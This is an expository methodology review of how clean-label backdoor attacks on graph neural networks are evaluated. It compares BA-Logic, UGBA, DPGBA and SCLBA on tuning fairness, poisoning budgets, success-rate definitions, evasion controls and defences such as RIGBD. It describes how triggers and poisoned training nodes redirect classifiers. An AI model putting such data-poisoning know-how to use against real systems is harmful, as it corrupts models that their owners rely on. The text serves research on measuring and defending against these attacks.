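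An experimenter can also deliberately favour the baselines. *SORA* (2026), which presents a method for training image classifiers to resist manipulated inputs, reports that at least as much time went into tuning many of the baselines as into tuning the new method. The new method's settings stayed fixed across datasets and architectures, while the baselines' settings were adjusted where necessary. If the new method still wins, extra tuning can't explain its lead.

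It is probably best to run an adapted graph attack with both the published and the re-tuned values. If tuning raised UGBA-C's score by only two points, the choice would hardly matter, but if it raised the score by twenty, the score with published values would be a poor measure of how well the attack can work without false labels.

### What two clean-label papers did

In *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks*, Sun and Dai (2025) ran their baseline, ERBA, with the parameters from its original paper. They compared it with SCLBA, their own attack on whole graphs, which uses a naturally occurring type of node as its trigger, such as a particular atom in a molecule. The attacker picks a type that has little importance in graphs outside the target class, then replaces a few nodes in each poisoned graph with nodes of that type.

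With 3% of the training graphs poisoned and three trigger nodes, SCLBA succeeds more than 99% of the time on all five datasets, while ERBA's success rates range from 19.6% to 58.1%. Sun and Dai say that they compare the attacks at this poisoning rate and trigger size, but also that they keep ERBA's original parameters. Both statements can be true only if ERBA's original experiments used the same values, or if Sun and Dai don't count the rate and trigger size as parameters.

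They attribute ERBA's low scores to its trigger, which contains links but no node features. That is plausible, but they also cite earlier evidence that ERBA's success depends on how densely its trigger is connected. Density is therefore an obvious hyperparameter to tune, and trying a few values would have shown whether ERBA can do much better.

SCLBA's settings matter less here. Even in the weakest setting that Sun and Dai report, with 1% of the graphs poisoned and a single trigger node, it succeeds 71.6% to 98.7% of the time and beats ERBA's score on every dataset.

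#### Two statements about the BA-Logic baselines

Zhang, Ma and Dai say that they tuned the hyperparameters of the compared methods on the validation set for a fair comparison. But in their notes on the individual attacks, they say they kept the original work's settings except for the listed changes. They may be using "settings" for design choices, such as the density of a random trigger, and "hyperparameters" for learning rates and loss weights, or they may have tuned only some of the baselines. Among the baselines, they mention a grid search (trying every combination from a list of values) only for OPS-GFS, one of the attacks from video.

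They give more detail about BA-Logic, whose two main hyperparameters they chose by grid search on each dataset's validation set. These are the margin $T$ by which a trigger's importance should exceed that of the clean neighbours, and the weight $\beta$ of the loss term that enforces this margin.

| Dataset | $T$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 32 | 0.8 |
| Pubmed | 32 | 0.8 |
| Flickr | 64 | 1.0 |
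| Arxiv | 72 | 1.2 |

Zhang, Ma and Dai explain that Arxiv needs higher values than Pubmed because its nodes have more neighbours, and that the attack may fail without them. This is a good argument for re-tuning the baselines too, because going from false labels to true ones is arguably a bigger change for UGBA than going from Pubmed to Arxiv is for BA-Logic.

They also test how sensitive BA-Logic is, multiplying $T$ by 0.2 to 1.5 and $\beta$ by 0 to 100. They conclude that it works well over a wide range, although very large values harm it. They don't report this test for the baselines, so readers can't tell whether UGBA-C's 68% on Cora is close to its best.

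To reconcile the two statements, a reader would need to know which hyperparameters the experimenters tuned for each baseline, what ranges they searched, how many trials they ran and how they chose the final values. The ranges matter because an attack designed for flipped labels may need values far from the published ones. If the chosen value is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it.

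"Performance on the validation set" is too vague a criterion, because it could mean clean accuracy, the success rate or a combination of the two. Tuning UGBA-C for clean accuracy might even lower its success rate. The criterion also has to fit the threat model. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can measure the success rate on a surrogate, but can't choose hyperparameters by testing them on the victim. BA-Logic uses a single pair of values for each dataset against all three architectures, which is at least compatible with this rule.

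Such gaps in reporting are common. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) examined 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 14% described the search strategy, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the search ranges. None reported everything on the paper's recommended checklist.

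### How much extra trials can add

Tuning can raise a reported score even if it doesn't improve the attack. Suppose an experimenter tries 20 settings that are all equally good, so that the success rates differ only by chance. If $F(v)$ is the probability that one run scores at most $v$, the best of $n$ runs scores at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^n$, because all $n$ runs have to. The expected best score is therefore

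$$\theta_n = \int v \, dF^n(v)$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 20 runs lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, this gives:

| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run over the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

If an experimenter reports the best of 20 runs for a new attack but a single run for the baseline, the new attack would therefore lead by 5.6 points on average even if the two were equally good. The lead would be much larger for less stable attacks. If SBA-Gen's spread of ±18.0 points on Cora is a standard deviation, the best of 20 runs would be about 34 points above the mean.

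The experimenter can easily remove this kind of gain by running the chosen setting again with new random seeds and reporting only the new runs, whose expected score is back at the mean. Averaging five runs per setting before choosing also helps, because it reduces the standard deviation from 3 points to 1.3 and the expected lead to 2.5 points.

Unsuitable baseline settings are a more serious possible explanation than chance for a lead as large as BA-Logic's, because repeating the run doesn't remove their effect. If some settings really are better than others, tuning produces a real gain, and the baseline needs the same opportunity to be tuned.

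#### When the winner depends on the number of trials

Dodge and colleagues compared two text classifiers, a logistic regression and a neural network, by trying 50 random hyperparameter settings of each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, while the neural network did better with more. Because the ranking depends on the number of trials, readers can't interpret it properly unless the paper reports that number.

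When methods are tuned with different numbers of trials, a win for the method with fewer trials still stands, since more trials wouldn't make it worse. If the method with more trials wins, the reason could be the method, the tuning or both. The same uncertainty would apply to BA-Logic's results if its baselines kept their published values.

Giving each attack the same number of trials doesn't guarantee fairness either. DPGBA has more loss terms to balance than GTA, so 20 trials explore its settings less thoroughly. The inventors of a new attack also know from experience which values are worth trying, and Dodge and colleagues point out that such knowledge is hard to measure. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of backdoor attacks on neural networks, leaves out methods with too many hyperparameters or highly variable results because they are difficult to reproduce.

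An experimenter can estimate how tuning affects each attack from completed runs, as long as they drew the settings at random. Suppose an attack succeeds 60%, 66% and 72% of the time under three settings. To estimate the expected best of two trials, the experimenter averages the better score from each possible pair, which gives $(66+72+72)/3 = 70\%$.

Dodge and colleagues' estimator gives 68.7% because it also counts pairs in which the same run appears twice. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) prove that this estimator is too low on average and recommend averaging over distinct runs instead. In one of their simulations with 25 runs, the bias was large enough to make the wrong text classifier look better. Plotting the corrected estimate against the number of trials for every attack would show whether UGBA-C has stopped improving or is still catching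 up.

### Attack budget as a curve

A success rate measured at one attack budget does not show how the attack performs at others. Zhang, Ma and Dai report the following results on Cora with smaller budgets than in their main comparison. Each cell gives the success rate and then the clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Poisoned nodes | EBA-C | UGBA-C | DPGBA-C | BA-Logic | BA-Logic's lead over UGBA-C |
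|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 / 82.5 | 15.3 / 81.1 | 17.9 / 81.0 | 65.2 / 83.1 | 49.9 points |
| 20 | 12.4 / 82.8 | 51.3 / 80.1 | 45.4 / 81.4 | 87.1 / 83.1 | 35.9 points |
| 30 | 15.6 / 82.3 | 62.2 / 80.7 | 50.8 / 80.4 | 92.2 / 82.4 | 30.0 points |
| 40 | 29.0 / 81.9 | 63.2 / 80.4 | 51.0 / 80.9 | 94.2 / 83.2 | 31.0 points |
| 50 | 29.2 / 81.0 | 63.2 / 79.9 | 51.2 / 80.8 | 96.1 / 81.9 | 32.8 points |

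BA-Logic's success rate is more than four times UGBA-C's with 10 poisoned nodes, but only about one and a half times with 30. It has the highest success rate at every budget, so the choice of budget changes only the size of its lead. The budget does change the order of the older attacks: DPGBA-C is slightly ahead of UGBA-C with 10 nodes and behind it from 20 onwards. The switch comes later on Pubmed, where DPGBA-C leads by 14.7 points with 20 nodes and trails by 9.6 with 30.

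Small budgets also make the comparison sensitive to minor errors. Going from 10 to 20 nodes adds 36 points to UGBA-C's success rate on Cora, or 3.6 per node. If a small candidate pool or a rounding rule leaves an attack a few nodes short in this range, its score may fall by 10 points or more, while the same error beyond 30 nodes would barely change the score.

Comparing how many nodes each attack needs for a given success rate can be more informative. On Cora, BA-Logic reaches 65% with 10 nodes, while UGBA-C reaches 63% with 50 and 68% with 100, so UGBA-C needs at least five times as many nodes to reach 65%. BA-Logic reaches 87% with 20 nodes, and UGBA-C does not reach that rate at any budget tested.

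The curve also depends on the budget at which the experimenter tuned each attack. Hyperparameters chosen for 100 poisoned nodes may be poor for 10, because the surrogate is trained on far fewer triggers. Zhang, Ma and Dai don't say whether they re-tuned any attack for the smaller budgets. An experimenter can re-tune at every budget or use one setting for the whole curve, but has to do the same for all attacks.

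Baselines should also be reported at several attack budgets. Wu and colleagues use five poisoning ratios in *BackdoorBench*. Sun and Dai test SCLBA at four poisoning rates and with three trigger sizes but report ERBA at only one budget, so readers can't tell whether ERBA would match SCLBA if given a larger one.

### Counts, rates and shares of the target class

An experimenter can fix the budget as a number of poisoned nodes, a percentage of the training set or a share of the target class. The three are equivalent within one experiment, but not when the dataset, the split or the target class changes. If each of Cora's seven classes has 20 labelled nodes, ten poisoned nodes are 7% of the training set and half of the target class. If half of the graph has labels and the target is class 0, ten nodes are less than 1% of the training set and about 6% of the target class.

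A constant rate can hide equally large differences. The next table converts Sun and Dai's 3% into other units, assuming that their random 80% training split preserves class proportions. The last column compares the three trigger nodes with the average graph size.

| Dataset | Poisoned graphs | Share of target class poisoned | Trigger as share of average graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 48 | 15% | 19% |
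| NCI1 | 99 | 6% | 10% |
| Mutagenicity | 104 | 7% | 10% |
| BZR_MD | 7 | 6% | 14% |
| TWITTER | 3,457 | 6% | 74% |

The share is highest on AIDS because Sun and Dai target the smaller of its two classes. If they targeted the larger class, the same 48 graphs would make up less than 4% of it.

The count of poisoned nodes is the closest measure of the attacker's effort, such as the number of accounts to which they must attach a trigger. The rate affects how strongly the poisoned nodes influence a loss averaged over all labelled nodes, and how likely a random inspection is to find one. The share of target-class examples that carry the trigger is especially important when the attack uses no false labels, because it determines how many clean examples of that class remain. If the share is only 6%, the model still has to learn the class's natural features to classify the rest.

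An experimenter who changes an attack from dirty-label to clean-label on the same data can keep the count and the rate the same, but not the share, because only the clean-label attacker uses up target-class examples. At least one of the three units must also change between datasets. The budgets in the main BA-Logic comparison fall from 3.7% of all nodes in the graph on Cora to 0.12% on Arxiv, so a difference in success between these datasets may partly reflect the budget.

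For comparing attacks on one dataset, the number of poisoned nodes is usually the simplest budget unit, provided every attack actually poisons the stated number. Readers can convert it into the other units if they also know the number of labelled nodes and the size of the target class.

### Why trigger size has to be fixed too

Tuning trigger size as a hyperparameter changes the attack budget. On BZR_MD, SCLBA's success rate rises from 86.5% with one trigger node to 97.1% with two and 99.7% with three, so a search for the highest success rate would tend to end at the largest size allowed. Tuning trigger size freely for one attack but fixing it for another would make the comparison as unequal as letting one attack poison more nodes.

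The number of trigger nodes isn't always a good measure of their influence. The average TWITTER graph has four nodes, so SCLBA's three trigger nodes replace most of it, while they replace a tenth of the average Mutagenicity graph. A fixed number is adequate for comparing attacks on one dataset, but comparing results across datasets also requires the trigger's size relative to the graph.

In the main BA-Logic comparison on Cora, both attacks poison 100 nodes, but ECGBA's one-node triggers add 100 new nodes to the training graph, while BA-Logic's three-node triggers add 300. An attacker using BA-Logic would therefore have to create three times as many fake accounts for the same budget of poisoned nodes.

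Results at smaller budgets allow a rough correction for the number of new nodes added in training. With 30 poisoned nodes on Cora, BA-Logic adds only 90 new nodes and succeeds 92% of the time, while ECGBA adds 100 and succeeds 35% of the time against a GCN. Adding more nodes therefore doesn't explain BA-Logic's lead over ECGBA.

Trigger size also matters at test time, when the attacker attaches a trigger to each node they want to redirect. If a GNN averages over a typical Cora node, its four neighbours and any trigger nodes linked directly to it, one trigger node contributes one sixth of the result and three contribute three eighths. Poisoning more training nodes wouldn't give ECGBA this advantage, so a fair comparison needs either ECGBA with three trigger nodes or BA-Logic with one. The experimenter would have to tune BA-Logic's margin $T$ again for the smaller trigger, because $T$ applies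 to the summed importance of all trigger nodes.

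## How attack success is measured

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on which test nodes the experimenter includes. If $V_A$ is the set of test nodes to which the attacker attaches a trigger, the simplest version is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{|V_A|}\sum_{v_i \in V_A} \mathbb{1}\left[f(\tilde{v}_i) = y_t\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the poisoned model $f$ assigns the triggered node $\tilde{v}_i$ to the target class $y_t$, and 0 otherwise. Some nodes in $V_A$ usually belong to the target class already, and a model that classifies them correctly adds to the score without any attack. The stricter version, $\text{ASR}_{\text{other}}$, is the same average over only those nodes whose true label $y_i$ differs from $y_t$. If target-class nodes make up a share $q$ of $V_A$, and the model puts a fraction $r$ of them in the target class once they carry a trigger, then

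$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = q\,r + (1-q)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{other}}$$

In the usual copy of Pubmed, 4,103 of the 19,717 nodes belong to class 0, or 20.8%. A test on a random tenth of the graph attaches triggers to about 1,972 nodes, of which about 410 are in class 0 and 1,562 are not. Suppose the model assigns all 410 to class 0 and the attack moves half of the others, 781 nodes, into class 0. The strict success rate is 50%, but the simple rate is 1,191 out of 1,972, or 60%. The simple rate would be about 21% even if the trigger had no effect.

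The simple version inflates the scores of weak attacks the most. An attack that converts 10% of the other nodes scores 29%, while one that converts 90% scores 92%, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 63. The distortion also depends on the target class. On Cora, a trigger with no effect would score about 7% if the attacker targeted the smallest class and about 30% if the attacker targeted the largest.

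### Which version the papers report

The UGBA, DPGBA and BA-Logic papers all describe ASR as an average over the attacked test nodes, and none mentions leaving out the target class. Their reported numbers give better clues about whether it was left out.

Dai, Lin and colleagues test earlier attacks on Pubmed after a defence that cuts links between dissimilar nodes and discards the labels of the nodes involved. The success rates of SBA-Samp, SBA-Gen and GTA are then 21.6%, 22.1% and 22.0%. All three have apparently fallen to about the same minimum, close to the share of nodes in class 0. For GTA, the defended model's clean accuracy is 83.8%, so it misclassifies 16.2% of clean nodes. Even if every error put a node from another class into class 0, that would be only 20.5% of the nodes from other classes. A success rate of 22.0% measured only on those nodes would require the triggers to still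 have some effect, so Dai, Lin and colleagues almost certainly include nodes already in the target class.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, report a much lower floor on the same dataset. Their defence, SimGuard, removes triggers during both training and testing, and reduces the success rates of SBA, GTA and UGBA on Pubmed to between 3.8% and 4.1%. They attribute the remaining successes to the few nodes that even a clean model puts in the target class. They must be using the strict version, which leaves out nodes that already belong to the target class. That class makes up a fifth of the graph, so if its nodes were counted, a rate near 4% would require the model to misclassify most of them, which a model with 85% accuracy can't do. A completely failed attack on Pubmed therefore scores 22% in one paper and 4% in another.

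BA-Logic appears to use the strict version. Zhang, Ma and Dai report that EBA-C with ten poisoned nodes succeeds on 0.69% of Pubmed's test nodes, while clean accuracy is 86.4%. If they had counted nodes from class 0, a success rate that low would mean the trigger had moved almost all of them out of class 0, even though its purpose is to move nodes into it.

DPGBA's results are harder to classify. Zhang, Dai and colleagues follow UGBA's protocol, and in their first comparison on Pubmed, the earlier attacks' scores without a defense match those in the UGBA paper to one decimal place. Yet they report exactly 0.0% for GTA and UGBA after an outlier detector removes the triggers, which is below either floor. They may have counted an attack as a failure whenever the detector removed its trigger, whatever the model predicted.

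If these inferences are right, some comparisons between papers need correcting. UGBA's published 92.3% on Pubmed would correspond to a strict rate of about 90%, and SBA-Samp's 30.4% to 12%. BA-Logic's lead over the original UGBA with 40 poisoned nodes would then be about five points, not three. The released code can confirm this, because it shows whether nodes whose label is already the target class are removed before the predictions are averaged. Anyone who adapts these attacks can easily print both rates.

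### Does the model need to be poisoned?

A high strict success rate doesn't prove that the model has learned a backdoor. The trigger's features may be so large, or so similar to those of the target class, that any GNN would change its prediction. That would be an evasion attack, which misleads a model at test time without interfering with its training.

To tell the two apart, the experimenter trains a second model on the unpoisoned graph, with the same split, architecture and training settings, and attaches the same triggers to the same test nodes. Together with the two models' predictions on nodes without triggers, this gives four rates. Each is the share of nodes from other classes that the model assigns to the target class:

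| | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Ordinary errors | Evasion rate |
| Poisoned model | Errors after poisoning | ASR |

If the ASR is 68% and the evasion rate is 5%, the attack depends on the poisoning. If the evasion rate is instead 60%, poisoning adds only eight points. An attacker who only wants the nodes misclassified may not care, but they would have risked tampering with the training data for little gain, and the attack should then be compared with evasion attacks.

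None of the three papers reports the evasion rate of its triggers, but a defence experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to measuring it for GTA and UGBA. They use an outlier detector that removes suspicious nodes from the training graph and doesn't run at test time. On three citation networks, it finds every trigger node with a direct link to a poisoned node. A model trained on what remains should have had almost no chance to learn the trigger, but the success rates are often still very high:

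| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 100.0% | 81.9% | 97.2% |
| UGBA | 100.0% | 0.0% | 15.5% |

GTA's triggers apparently mislead models trained without them, as do UGBA's on Cora. This falls short of a clean-model control because the poisoned nodes presumably kept their false labels. Liu and colleagues also report detection and success in separate tables, which may come from different runs. But a few false labels alone would hardly make a model assign every triggered node to the target class. A likely cause of these misclassifications is that both attacks' triggers have outlying features.

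Published evasion attacks show that such high rates are plausible. Dai, Lin and colleagues compare UGBA with two of them, TDGIA and AGIA, which inject nodes only at test time. Against three defended models, these two attacks have success rates of 56% to 79% on Flickr and 42% to 74% on Arxiv. The top of each range is higher than the scores of UGBA-C and DPGBA-C on the same dataset, although the attack budgets and victim models differ.

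Whether BA-Logic's triggers would mislead a clean model is an open question. Its loss term makes the surrogate's target-class score very sensitive to the trigger's features, and a clean GCN could well share some of that sensitivity. In an appendix, Zhang, Ma and Dai measure how important the triggers are to what they call "clean models", but then describe the result as a property of backdoored GNNs. If the models really were clean, the high importance they report would be a sign of evasion. On the other hand, BA-Logic succeeds more often with more poisoned nodes, which suggests that the victim does learn from them. (The evidence is indirect, because the generator also trains against a surrogate that has seen more triggers.)

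Training the extra model takes little compute. The control also helps explain why an adapted attack scores poorly. For example, an evasion rate of 30% and an ASR of 32% would mean that the victim learned almost nothing from the poisoned nodes.

### What every attack in a comparison must share

Zhang, Ma and Dai run their adapted baselines under one protocol, so the protocol's details affect all the baselines. Those details matter more when a reader compares scores from different papers or an experimenter copies a baseline's score from its original paper.

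#### The data split

Success rates under inductive and transductive splits are not comparable. In an inductive split, the experimenter hides the test nodes until the victim model has finished training. In a transductive split, the training graph includes the test nodes without their labels, so the attacker can train the trigger generator on the nodes they will later attack.

All three papers use inductive splits. Two of them, by Dai, Lin and colleagues and by Zhang, Dai and colleagues, hide 20% of the nodes, while the third, by Zhang, Ma and Dai, hides 50%. Each measures attack success rate (ASR) on half of the hidden nodes and clean accuracy on the other half. Hiding more nodes makes the ASR estimate more precise. On Cora, an ASR of 68% has a standard error of about 2.8 points when 20% of the nodes are hidden (about 271 test nodes) and about 1.8 points when 50% are hidden (about 677).

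Hiding nodes also removes their links from the training graph. A Cora node has four neighbours on average. About 3.2 of them remain if a random 20% of nodes are hidden, and two remain if half are. Suppose the GNN averages over a node, its neighbours and one trigger node. The trigger node then contributes about 19% of the average in training when 20% of nodes are hidden, and 25% when half are. If test nodes have all their neighbours, it contributes about 17% at test time. Hiding more nodes therefore increases the trigger's influence in training relative to test time, which can affect attacks differently.

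The share of nodes with labels has to be the same too, because the size of the candidate pool depends on it.

#### The target class

Always targeting class 0, as the papers on UGBA and BA-Logic do, makes the attacks comparable. But the results may not extend to other classes, given how much the success of Xing and colleagues' attack varied between classes. A comparison that targets every class, or at least a small, a medium and a large one, would show whether the ranking of the attacks depends on the target class.

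A study can also fix a rule for choosing the target class instead of fixing a class number. In *Stealthy Yet Effective*, a study of whole-graph attacks, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) target the smallest class of each dataset to represent a realistic case in which the target is rare. This is a harder test for a clean-label attack because it leaves fewer candidates to poison. It also means that mistakenly counting target-class examples distorts the measured success rate less.

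#### Surrogate and victim models

The three papers use a two-layer GCN as the surrogate for every attack, but their victim models differ. UGBA and DPGBA use GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, while BA-Logic's main comparison uses GCN, GAT and GIN. BA-Logic's average over three architectures is therefore not the same measure as the average in the other two papers. Zhang, Ma and Dai found that BA-Logic works slightly less well against GraphSAGE, which samples neighbours instead of using all of them, so replacing GraphSAGE with GIN may have raised BA-Logic's average a little.

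A GCN victim has the same architecture as the surrogate, so the attack doesn't have to transfer to a different one. Reporting this result separately is more informative, because including it in the average would overstate how well an attack that depends heavily on the match works against an unknown victim.

#### Runs, seeds and spread

Dai, Lin and colleagues average 15 runs, five for each architecture, as do Zhang, Dai and colleagues. Zhang, Ma and Dai report a separate average of five runs for each victim. They list one random seed, 3407, and don't say what changes from run to run. If every run starts from that seed, all five may use the same split and poisoned nodes, and would hardly differ. Averaging them then wouldn't reduce the error from an unusual split. Their main results table also gives no standard deviations.

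Each run should repeat every step that involves chance, including splitting the data, selecting nodes, and training the generator and the victim model. Every attack should use the same list of seeds so that the attacks can be compared split by split. Suppose one attack scores 60%, 70% and 80% on three splits, and another scores 55%, 65% and 75%. The first leads by exactly five points on every split, but reporting only each attack's mean and standard deviation (10 points for both) could make this consistent lead look like noise.

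### Clean accuracy and visibility

A model that assigns every node to the target class has an ASR of 100%, but on Pubmed its clean accuracy would be about 21%, too low to be useful. A weaker bias toward the target class can also inflate ASR, so every success rate should be reported with the clean accuracy of the same model and that of an unpoisoned one. Wang, Sun and colleagues report the difference between these two accuracies as the clean accuracy drop.

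Overall accuracy may not reveal a small bias towards the target class. If poisoning makes the model assign an extra 3% of ordinary nodes to class 0, its accuracy may barely change, especially if many of these nodes were already misclassified. The lower left cell of the table above would show the increase.

A fair comparison must also weigh an attack's success against how easily a defender can detect its triggers. Wang, Sun and colleagues train anomaly detectors and report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned graph as more anomalous than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. When they convert earlier attacks to clean labels, the attacks become harder to detect but succeed less often. Ranking those attacks by success alone would miss the improvement in stealth.

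UGBA and DPGBA limit how unusual their triggers may look, in different ways, and GTA doesn't. If GTA-C, UGBA-C and DPGBA-C are compared with only these built-in limits, part of any difference in success may come from differences in the limits. A fairer test sets the same limit for all three, such as a maximum AUC under a given detector, and maximizes each attack's success within it.

The limit on how many nodes a defense removes has to suit the attack budget. Zhang, Dai and colleagues remove the 3% of nodes that their outlier detector finds most unusual, which is ample for Cora with ten poisoned nodes and 30 trigger nodes. In BA-Logic's comparison on Cora, three-node triggers add 300 nodes to the 1,354 in the training graph. Even with a perfect detector, removing 3% of the nodes would eliminate only 50, a sixth of the trigger nodes. The trigger nodes make up 18% of the poisoned graph, so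 a defender might notice them from their number alone.

A trigger that evades one detector may not evade another. DPGBA's triggers, for example, are designed to evade a detector, but Liu and colleagues found that the triggers are nearly identical to each other. Their detection method uses this similarity to find all of DPGBA's triggers on Cora without flagging any clean nodes. A comparison should therefore include at least one detector that none of the attacks trained against.

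### Comparisons under defences

Comparing attacks under a defence raises all these measurement problems, and the results also depend on the defence's settings. A low success rate can mean that the defence removed the backdoor, that it stopped the model from predicting the target class, or that it ruined the model. The defence RIGBD looks for poisoned nodes and then retrains the model to move them out of the target class. In an extreme example from tests by Liu and colleagues, it cuts DPGBA's success rate on Cora to zero, but clean accuracy is 1.85%, compared with about 14% for guessing at random among the seven classes.

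Liu and colleagues therefore also measure a recovery rate, the share of attacked nodes that get back the prediction they had before the attack. Even a version of RIGBD that receives a perfect list of the poisoned nodes restores only 15.9% of nodes attacked by GTA on Cora, although it cuts the success rate to zero. Most nodes leave the target class and end up in another wrong one. Liu and colleagues derive an expected recovery rate of

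$$\frac{1-\rho}{K-1}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\rho$ the share of attacked nodes that the model already put in the target class. They assume that the trigger dominates a node's features and that retraining spreads the nodes evenly over the other classes. With seven equally common classes, the formula gives 14.3%, close to the measured value. The measure suits SimGuard, which deletes triggers and so restores the original input, but it captures a real difference that ASR misses.

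#### RIGBD and unflipped labels

BA-Logic withstands RIGBD far better than any other attack in the comparison by Zhang, Ma and Dai:

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA-C | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| UGBA-C | 0.16% | 0.09% | 0.33% | 0.19% |
| BA-Logic | 95.47% | 93.01% | 94.86% | 93.23% |

RIGBD drops links at random and identifies nodes whose predictions change a lot. When a node with a false label loses its trigger, its prediction returns to its original class, so RIGBD detects it. In a clean-label attack, the node already belongs to the target class, so losing the trigger changes its prediction little.

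True labels can't be the whole explanation, because UGBA-C and DPGBA-C also leave all labels unchanged. If true labels were enough to hide poisoned nodes from RIGBD, both attacks should have kept most of the roughly 60% to 70% success rates they reach without a defense. BA-Logic's design even suggests the opposite result, because it poisons nodes that a clean model is unsure about and makes the trigger dominate their predictions. Removing the trigger should therefore change those predictions more than in the other two attacks.

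RIGBD may have ruined the models poisoned by UGBA-C and DPGBA-C, as it did in some of Liu and colleagues' tests. Success rates of 0.01% to 0.09% on Pubmed are far below the 4% or so that ordinary errors produce, so RIGBD seems to have pushed nodes away from the target class generally. Zhang, Ma and Dai don't list clean accuracy for these runs. Alternatively, BA-Logic's triggers may mislead even clean models, in which case a defence that breaks a learned association wouldn't stop them. The evasion rate, the clean accuracy under RIGBD and a count of the poisoned nodes that RIGBD finds would help distinguish these explanations.

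#### Defences tuned against one attack

Zhang, Ma and Dai also designed four defences. The first penalises the victim model during training if a single neighbour dominates a prediction, and the second cuts links to such neighbours before training. The third combines the votes of several models, and the fourth repeatedly hides important links during training and penalises large changes in the prediction. They tuned all four against BA-Logic and then applied them to every attack.

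Tuning the defences to stop BA-Logic should bias the comparison against it. The baselines face the same settings, so their success rates are probably higher than they would be under defences tuned against them. On Pubmed, the baseline ECGBA succeeds 37% to 43% of the time without a defence and 52% to 56% with any of the four defences. BA-Logic still has the highest success rate in every case, and its lead over the baselines may be understated.

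The bias concerns only the ranking. How well BA-Logic resists defences in absolute terms depends on how hard its designers tried to defeat it, and a team with no stake in the attack might find better settings for the defences. BA-Logic's success also comes with lower accuracy on clean data. Under the first defence on Pubmed, it succeeds 89.5% of the time, but clean accuracy is 67.2%, compared with 86.5% for a defended model without an attack. An owner who knew the normal accuracy would probably not deploy that model.

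An experimenter can avoid the bias by tuning each defence separately against every attack, which represents a defender who knows which attack to expect. To represent a defender who doesn't know, the experimenter can choose each defence's settings on clean data, for instance the strongest settings that reduce accuracy by at most two points, and keep them fixed for all attacks.
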